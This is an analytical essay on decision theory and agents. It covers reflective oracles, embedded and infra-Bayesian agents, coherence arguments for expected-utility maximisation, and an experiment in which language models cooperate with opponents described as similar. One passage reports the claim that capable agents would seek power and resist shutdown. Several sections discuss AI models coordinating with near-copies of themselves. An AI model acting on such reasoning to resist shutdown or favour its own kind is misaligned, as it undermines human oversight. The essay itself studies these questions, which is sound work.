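An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, a and b, whose values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. A yes means a is at least as good as b, and a no means b is at least as good as a. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. An optimal Bayesian agent is therefore a program that uses the oracle, so the list of all such programs includes it.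 Leike and colleagues proved that the resulting class of environments contains every computable one, as well as computable games whose other players are Bayesian agents with priors over the same class. They also found a reflective oracle that an ordinary program can approximate ever more closely, although the program can't compute how close its approximation is.

#### Convergence to equilibrium

An earlier theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer implies that the agents' play converges to an approximate equilibrium if they know which repeated game they are playing and that the others are Bayesian too. If they don't know the game, their play may not converge to one. In one example, two agents repeatedly choose heads or tails, and the first wins when their choices match. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always chooses heads. Each could win every round by changing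 its policy. But each has a bad prior of the kind described earlier, which makes any departure from its pattern look disastrous, so neither ever tries one, even though the true hypothesis is among those each agent considers.

More exploration solves this problem. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each agent's policy is within that margin of a best reply tends to 1. The result covers only histories that occur, so an agent may respond badly in situations it never meets.

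None of this guarantees cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described above, two Bayesian agents may end up cooperating forever or defecting forever, depending on their priors, and both outcomes are equilibria. If the agents care only about the current round, defection is the only equilibrium.

The oracle also doesn't provide a complete class theorem. Leike and colleagues prove results about best replies and convergence, not about which policies are undominated. Their class of environments contains every computable one, including the buddy environments described earlier, so every deterministic policy is admissible. Demski and Garrabrant add that these agents need unlimited computing power, so the theory doesn't describe an agent smaller than its world.

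### Agents that predict their own acts

The agents in Leike and colleagues' construction still treat their own acts as inputs from outside the environment. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their agent has a prior over whole *universes*, each of which specifies both what the agent does and what it observes. Its own act is then evidence about which universe it is in. After history h and act a, it predicts the observation e with probability

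ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over universes λ, and w(λ | h, a) is the probability of λ once the agent has taken its own act into account. The agent chooses acts by these probabilities, so it follows the version of evidential decision theory that treats the next act as evidence.

If the prior gives the actual universe a positive probability, a standard theorem implies that the agent's predictions become accurate, including those about itself. But the actual universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on its prior, so choosing a different prior can change which universe is actual. Wald's statistician could choose any prior without affecting the true distribution, but here even the choice of prior isn't independent of the state.

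Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable priors nevertheless exist, once with reflective oracles and again with a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. The new oracle is closer to ordinary Bayesian prediction, but all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

#### How sure an agent must be that it faces a copy

One example shows what the theory implies about cooperation. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same prior as its own.

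Let q be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy. If the other is a copy, it will do whatever the agent does. If it isn't, the agent's act is no evidence about the other's act. The probability that the other cooperates is therefore higher by q if the agent cooperates than if it defects. With these payoffs, cooperating is better when q is above 1/2.

Suppose both agents have defected for k rounds, and let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have done so. This history requires one draw of such a policy if the agents are copies and two if they are not, so the odds in favour of a copy are α to (1 − α)m. The agents start to cooperate once α exceeds m/(1 + m). For example, if α is 0.2, they defect until m falls below 0.25 and then cooperate forever. But if 10 per cent of policies, weighted by the prior, would defect forever, m never falls below 0.1, so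 agents with an α of 0.05 will never cooperate.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players know that they are copies, whereas these agents have to infer it from many rounds of identical defections. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, since a description of two identical agents is only about half as long as a description of two different ones. This argument supports choosing a prior that leads to cooperation, but it doesn't prove that learning will produce cooperation.

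#### What the equilibrium guarantees

Meulemans and colleagues proved that their agents converge in repeated games to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium* if their priors include the actual universe and allow for every possible history. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, and its observations nearly match those beliefs. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection can both meet this definition.

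In more general environments, where the agents must also learn what rewards their acts bring, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that departing from its policy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. Like the agent that always takes the left path, it never departs, so it never finds out whether its belief is true. Predicting its own acts gives this agent a well-defined probability for every outcome, but doesn't ensure that the probabilities for untried acts are reasonable.

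Their main results don't include a complete class theorem. Direction (b) provides a prior for every admissible policy. The result about deterministic policies is similar, but it provides suitable beliefs for every deterministic policy, good or bad.

### Agents that plan for the worst case

*Infra-Bayesian* agents can use a hypothesis that describes only part of the world. A hypothesis can be a set of environments, such as all those in which a slot machine pays out between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. The agent doesn't assign probabilities within the set. It rates each policy by its lowest expected payoff across the set and chooses the policy with the highest rating. The true environment only has to be somewhere in the set, so the agent can leave out details it has no room to describe.

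An agent that plans for the worst case can abandon its own plan. Suppose an agent will see a signal with probability 1/2 and must then choose X or Y. In environment 1, X yields 10 and Y yields 4, and the agent gets nothing if there is no signal. In environment 2, X yields 2 and Y yields 5, and the agent gets 10 if there is no signal. Before the signal, planning to choose X guarantees an expected payoff of 5, while planning to choose Y guarantees only 2. After the signal, X seems to guarantee only 2 and Y guarantees 4, so the agent would switch to Y.

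Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping track of the reward the agent would have received in each environment without the signal. It adds this reward, weighted by its probability, as an offset. Here the offset is 0 in environment 1 and 5 in environment 2, so the agent still prefers X.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first working implementation, which includes a test on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α fills the opaque box with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The agent's expected payoff is therefore

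10[(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + 1 − p,

which rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls with p when α is below 0.55.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, two-boxed when it was below, and earned the highest possible expected payoff in each case. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to be cautious about. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and included the predictor's response to each. Any method that finds the ex ante best policy would do the same.

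Another experiment shows the effect of caution more directly. One of two slot machines paid out more often than the other, but in some worlds it was a trap that occasionally lost the agent 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds had a trap, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1 per cent to have one had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 per cent of worlds had a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world, so the experiment tested the effect of a badly chosen prior and did not test what happens when the true world is missing from the hypotheses.

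The implementation handles only problems with a single situation, finitely many outcomes and a small number of hypotheses. It doesn't yet cover an agent that must plan a sequence of different decisions, let alone one that must model a world larger than itself.

The paper proves no complete class theorem, but a short argument gives a version of direction (b) for worst-case agents when there are finitely many environments. Let r₁, …, r_k be the payoffs of an admissible policy. Score any policy with payoffs x₁, …, x_k by the smallest of the differences x₁ − r₁, …, x_k − r_k. The admissible policy scores zero. A policy with a positive score would do better in every environment and would therefore dominate it, which is impossible. So every admissible policy is best in the worst case once we add a suitable offset to the payoff in each environment. (Infra-Bayesian offsets can't be negative, but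 adding the same constant to all of them fixes this without changing the ranking.)

This argument holds even when the set of payoffs isn't convex, because it doesn't mix policies. It covers the earlier example in which a policy earned 1/4 in each of two environments and was admissible but not optimal for any prior. However, if the list contains every response function, every policy is admissible, so every policy is best in the worst case for some choice of offsets.

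## From the theorem to claims about agents in general

Some writers on AI safety use the complete class theorem or similar results to predict how capable agents that no one has built yet will behave. The argument has four steps.

1. An agent with a dominated policy passes up a free improvement.
2. The things that make agents capable, such as training, competition and their own reasoning, push them away from such policies.
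3. Every policy that nothing dominates is optimal for some prior.
4. A capable agent will therefore behave as if it had a prior and maximised its expected payoff.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) reports in *There are no coherence theorems* that arguments of this kind have circulated for about fifteen years. People who make these arguments usually add that such an agent is likely to seek power and resources and to resist shutdown.

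The first three steps all require act-state independence. In step 1, the agent can improve without losing anything only if the states stay the same when it changes its policy. A one-boxer who switches to two-boxing adopts the dominant policy and loses almost a million dollars. In step 2, competition rewards what a policy earns, so when a predictor can read policies, competition between whole policies favours one-boxers. Step 3 is the theorem, whose proof uses the same states and weights for every policy.

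Most of the published criticism concerns other parts of the argument.

### Incomplete preferences

Thornley argues that no theorem supports the conclusion. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive expected utility from axioms about preferences, without reference to dominated policies. Arguments about bets that are certain to lose money restrict only an agent's credences. The complete class theorem connects dominance with expected payoff, but it assumes the agent's preferences are transitive and *complete*. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Without completeness, step 1 of the proof can't give each policy a number in each state.

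Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If the dollar makes no difference, her preferences are incomplete, and she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

The usual argument against such gaps is that they lead to dominated choices. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. She might turn down A for a later choice between A− and B, and then take A−, even though she could have had A. Thornley replies that she can avoid this by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After turning down A, she would take B, which doesn't go against her preferences because she doesn't prefer A− to B.

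This rule never forces her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee her offers and later choices. Suppose she turns down X to choose between Y and Z. She would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than X. If the rule forbids Y because it is worse than X, then Z must be no worse than X. Z also can't be worse than Y, since transitivity would then make it worse than X.

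Critics answer that decision theory is about what agents do, and that an agent following this rule behaves like one with complete preferences. Someone who refuses A, takes B and then declines to swap it for A− could value A and B equally.

The critics are right about a single sequence of choices, but the same person might choose B if offered A or B, and A− if offered A− or B. No single set of payoffs for the three outcomes fits both of these choices and her preference for A over A−, because the choices require B to be worth at least as much as A, and A− at least as much as B.

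The critics can reply that she should plan for both situations together. Suppose a coin toss determines which situation she faces. Taking B in the first and A− in the second gives her an even chance of B or A−. Taking A in the first and B in the second would give her an even chance of A or B, which is better. An agent who settles her policy in advance would therefore avoid the first combination. But this reply assumes that her plan doesn't affect the coin, so it relies on independence too. It also doesn't apply to an agent who faces each situation without planning for the other.

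Appealing to behaviour also leaves open what the preferences are about. Suppose someone keeps paying to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. She is wasting money if she cares only about flavours, but not if she enjoys swapping. If we choose her payoffs afterwards to fit whatever she did, we can't use the argument to predict what she will do.

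Some participants in the debate thought the claim about agents followed trivially from the complete class theorem. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the claim as a precise conjecture about a class of games and disproves it with a counterexample.

### Which prior?

Jessica Taylor, who posted the coin-forecasting counterexample as jessicata, made a different objection in the comments on *Complete Class*. She pointed out that a choice can be optimal for some set of weights without having been produced by maximising with those weights. Her example was Nash bargaining, in which two people choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains.

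Suppose two people's gains x and y must satisfy x + 2y ≤ 12, and they choose x = 6 and y = 3. This outcome maximises a weighted sum with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, but so does every other outcome with x + 2y = 12, including 12 for the first person and nothing for the second. The weights therefore don't explain the choice. If the limit is 2x + y ≤ 12 instead, the two people choose x = 3 and y = 6, and we have to reverse the weights to fit the new choice. Demski largely agreed with Taylor and wanted to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory her objection would lead to.

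The same thing can happen with states in place of people. An agent that maximises the product of its payoffs in two states would choose (6, 3) from the first set of options and (3, 6) from the second. No available option dominates either choice, but no single prior over the states is consistent with both.

A defender of the argument can again combine the two problems. If they are equally likely, the agent averages 4.5 in each state. It would average 6 in each state by choosing (12, 0) in the first problem and (0, 12) in the second, so its overall policy is dominated. The theorem therefore yields a single prior only if the pressure towards better policies acts on everything the agent might do, and the policy doesn't affect which problems the agent faces.

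Even then, the prior may not match what the agent believes. In the example with two urns, a player could be 99 per cent sure that the ball came from urn 1 but always name urn 2. By her own probabilities, her expected loss is 9.9, while always naming urn 1 would have an expected loss of 0.06. Yet no rule dominates hers, because her rule loses nothing if the ball came from urn 2. The theorem provides a prior that fits her behaviour, but it gives urn 1 a probability of at most 0.146.

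In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objects that the theorem describes only local optima. It implies that for any rule outside the complete class, some Bayesian rule improves on it, but it doesn't identify a good rule. He would rather have a dominated rule that is close to the best overall than an undominated rule that is far from it. His objection also weakens step 2, since training might produce a very capable agent whose policy is still slightly worse than another in every state.

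Steinhardt prefers methods that come with a guarantee. For example, a gambler who sees other people's bets before each horse race can, over many races, do almost as well as the best of them, even if there are a billion of them and no matter what determines the winners. But this guarantee limits ordinary regret, not policy regret, so it doesn't cover a gambler whose own bets change the odds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, replied that Bayesianism is meant as a background theory, not a toolbox. When a non-Bayesian method works, he said, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why it works. This is a reasonable answer to a statistician who wants to know why some methods succeed, but it is less useful for predicting an unfamiliar agent, because someone explaining the agent's behavior afterwards can choose whatever prior fits. If the environment responds to the policy, there may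 also be no such explanation, because an admissible policy may not be optimal under any prior.

The argument assumes act-state independence, a finite problem, and an agent that has complete and transitive preferences and can randomise. Under these assumptions, if nothing dominates the agent's policy as a whole, some prior makes that policy optimal. This doesn't imply that the agent holds that prior or calculates expected payoffs. It also doesn't imply that the agent seeks power, because for some payoffs the optimal policy is to do nothing.

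### Agents that choose their successors

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post from April 2026, derives expected utility without assuming payoffs or mentioning dominance. In its setup, a retiring leader must choose a successor, who will then face one of several scenarios. Each scenario is a list of available actions, with a probability distribution over outcomes for each action.

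The post calls an agent *consequentialist* if its choice depends only on this list. Suppose a candidate would produce the same outcomes as a consequentialist leader in every scenario. The leader is *reflectively stable* if, for every such candidate, the leader's choice leads to the same overall distribution of outcomes as appointing that candidate. An organisation whose leaders lack this property will drift away from its present way of acting.

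The post proves that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, a consequentialist is reflectively stable exactly when it maximises expected utility, using further utility functions to break ties. The main idea is that choosing a successor also means choosing from a list of outcome distributions. If the leader's choices in two scenarios point in opposite directions, one can construct two succession problems with identical lists in which different candidates act as the leader would. A consequentialist must choose the same distribution from both lists, so it can't be stable in both problems. The post then uses a separating hyperplane, as in the complete class theorem, but here it gives the utilities of outcomes instead of the probabilities of states.

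The argument also assumes independence. The post specifies that the probabilities of the scenarios don't depend on which successor the leader chooses. In the proof that maximisers are stable, each candidate's expected utility is an average over the scenarios, with the same weights for every candidate.

Without this assumption, a leader may appoint someone who will act differently from her, as Newcomb's problem shows. Suppose the scenarios are a full box and an empty box, and the predictor fills the box only if the leader appoints a one-boxer. A leader who maximises expected money would take both boxes in either scenario, because doing so yields $1,000 more. But she would appoint a one-boxer, because that yields $1 million, while appointing a two-boxer yields $1,000.

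A similar example works for any utility function that ranks some outcome above another. If we required stability even when the scenarios depend on the successor, the theorem would still imply that a stable consequentialist maximises expected utility, but the example would show that an expected utility maximiser isn't stable. So no consequentialist, as the post defines the term, could meet the stronger requirement. To meet it, an agent would have to consider more than the list in front of it, such as how the box came to be full.

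The post suggests that a similar theorem might apply to thinking, because choosing a thought is a little like choosing one's future self. It also notes weaknesses in this comparison. For example, thinking improves predictions, so it may not help to treat the probabilities of later observations as independent of one's thoughts.

### How much dependence matters

Without act-state independence, how much the original argument proves depends on what we count as a state. If states are facts such as the contents of a box, step 2 is false, because a dominated policy can earn the most. If states are whole environments, including their responses to each policy, steps 1 and 2 are sound but step 3 can fail. If the list of environments includes every possible response, no policy is dominated, so the argument doesn't rule out any policies.

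Bell and colleagues expect most environments to respond mainly to acts, so one defence is that independence holds closely enough in practice. They also point out that learners that compare acts can find the best policy in some policy-dependent problems, such as rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's probability of playing each move.

We can estimate how close to independence is close enough for dominance reasoning. Suppose one policy dominates another, switching between them changes the probability of any event by at most δ, and the dominated policy's payoffs across the states lie within a range of width R. The change in probabilities can then favour the dominated policy by at most δR. The dominant policy is therefore at most δR worse in expectation, and it is better if its payoff is more than δR higher in every state.

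In Newcomb's problem, where the stakes are a thousand times the advantage of two-boxing, this gives the familiar limit of 0.001 for δ. In an ordinary purchase, where the stakes are perhaps ten times the advantage of the better option, a δ of 0.05 would do no harm. A small dependence therefore matters when it affects something much more valuable than the difference between the acts. A car's policy may affect only a few other drivers, but a collision with one of them is far worse than losing the minute that aggressive driving saves.

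Bell and colleagues also think policy-dependence is common when AI systems interact with people or other AI systems. For example, viewers may avoid a cat video because they expect the recommendation system to fill their feed with more, so the success of one recommendation depends on the system's policy.

AI systems also meet near-copies of themselves. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that interacting agents often run on the same model or model family, partly because users all want one of the few most capable models. Even models from different companies make similar errors. The acts of two such agents may therefore be strongly correlated, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

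### Language models and similar opponents

Kundu and colleagues tested whether information about similarity makes language models cooperate. They instructed nine models to maximise their own points in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues used: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0.

Kundu and colleagues told the model in the prompt that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They added that both agents were independently maximising their own points and had both received this information. They dropped an earlier version, which said only that the model was X per cent similar to its opponent, because models interpreted it in at least three ways. They collected ten answers for each condition.

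When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. The table shows what happened when it did.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from never to always, becoming complete at 60 to 80 per cent similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70 per cent at a similarity of 80 per cent, then fell to zero |
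| GPT 5.4 mini | Stayed at zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

Six of the nine models thus came to choose the act that is strictly dominated when the states are the other player's acts. Kundu and colleagues used another model to check the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout and concern for the total payoff was mostly absent, so generosity wasn't the main reason for the choice. Reasoning of the form "we will probably choose alike" became more common as similarity increased, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases.

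The thresholds can be explained by expected payoffs. Many models treated the similarity score as the probability b that the other agent would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2b and defecting has 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 1/2. A few assumed that a dissimilar agent would do the opposite. Defecting then has an expected payoff of b + 3(1 − b), so cooperating is better only when b is above 3/4. When the experimenters increased the benefit of cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference.

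Kundu and colleagues also define a kind of equilibrium that fits much of this behaviour. All the players use the same policy, and each assumes that if she switched to another, every other player would, with probability b, make the same switch. The policy is in equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, so the policy is ratifiable, and when b is 1 the policy is the ex ante best one for exact copies. With two players, an equilibrium policy earns at most R(1 − b) less than the best shared policy, where R is the range of a player's payoffs. But some games have no such equilibrium when b is between 0 and 1.

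The experiment measures how models respond to a stated similarity, which may be false. In a second set of tests, the prompt attributed the score to one of ten sources, including sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified scores from random sequences as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude treated these scores much like the others. A meaningless score could lead such a model to cooperate with GPT 5.4 mini, which always defects and would get 3 points while its partner got nothing.

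Similarity scores based on the models' actual answers gave mixed results. Kundu and colleagues compared five models on four sets of test questions, told each pair how similar their answers were, and had them play each other. When the scores came from questions about moral choices, the average payoff was 1.73, close to three-quarters of the way from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for mutual cooperation. When they came from a very difficult academic exam, on which the models' answers often differed, it was 1.02. When the models judged their own similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations on the same exam, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

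These models were fairly cheap, and most of the tests used little reasoning. More capable models may be better at detecting meaningless scores, but they won't necessarily return to defection. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding from evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. According to step 2 of the argument, greater capability will drive agents away from dominated policies. But if more capable models also act on this view of decision theory, they will be more willing to choose a dominated act when they think their opponent reasons as they do.
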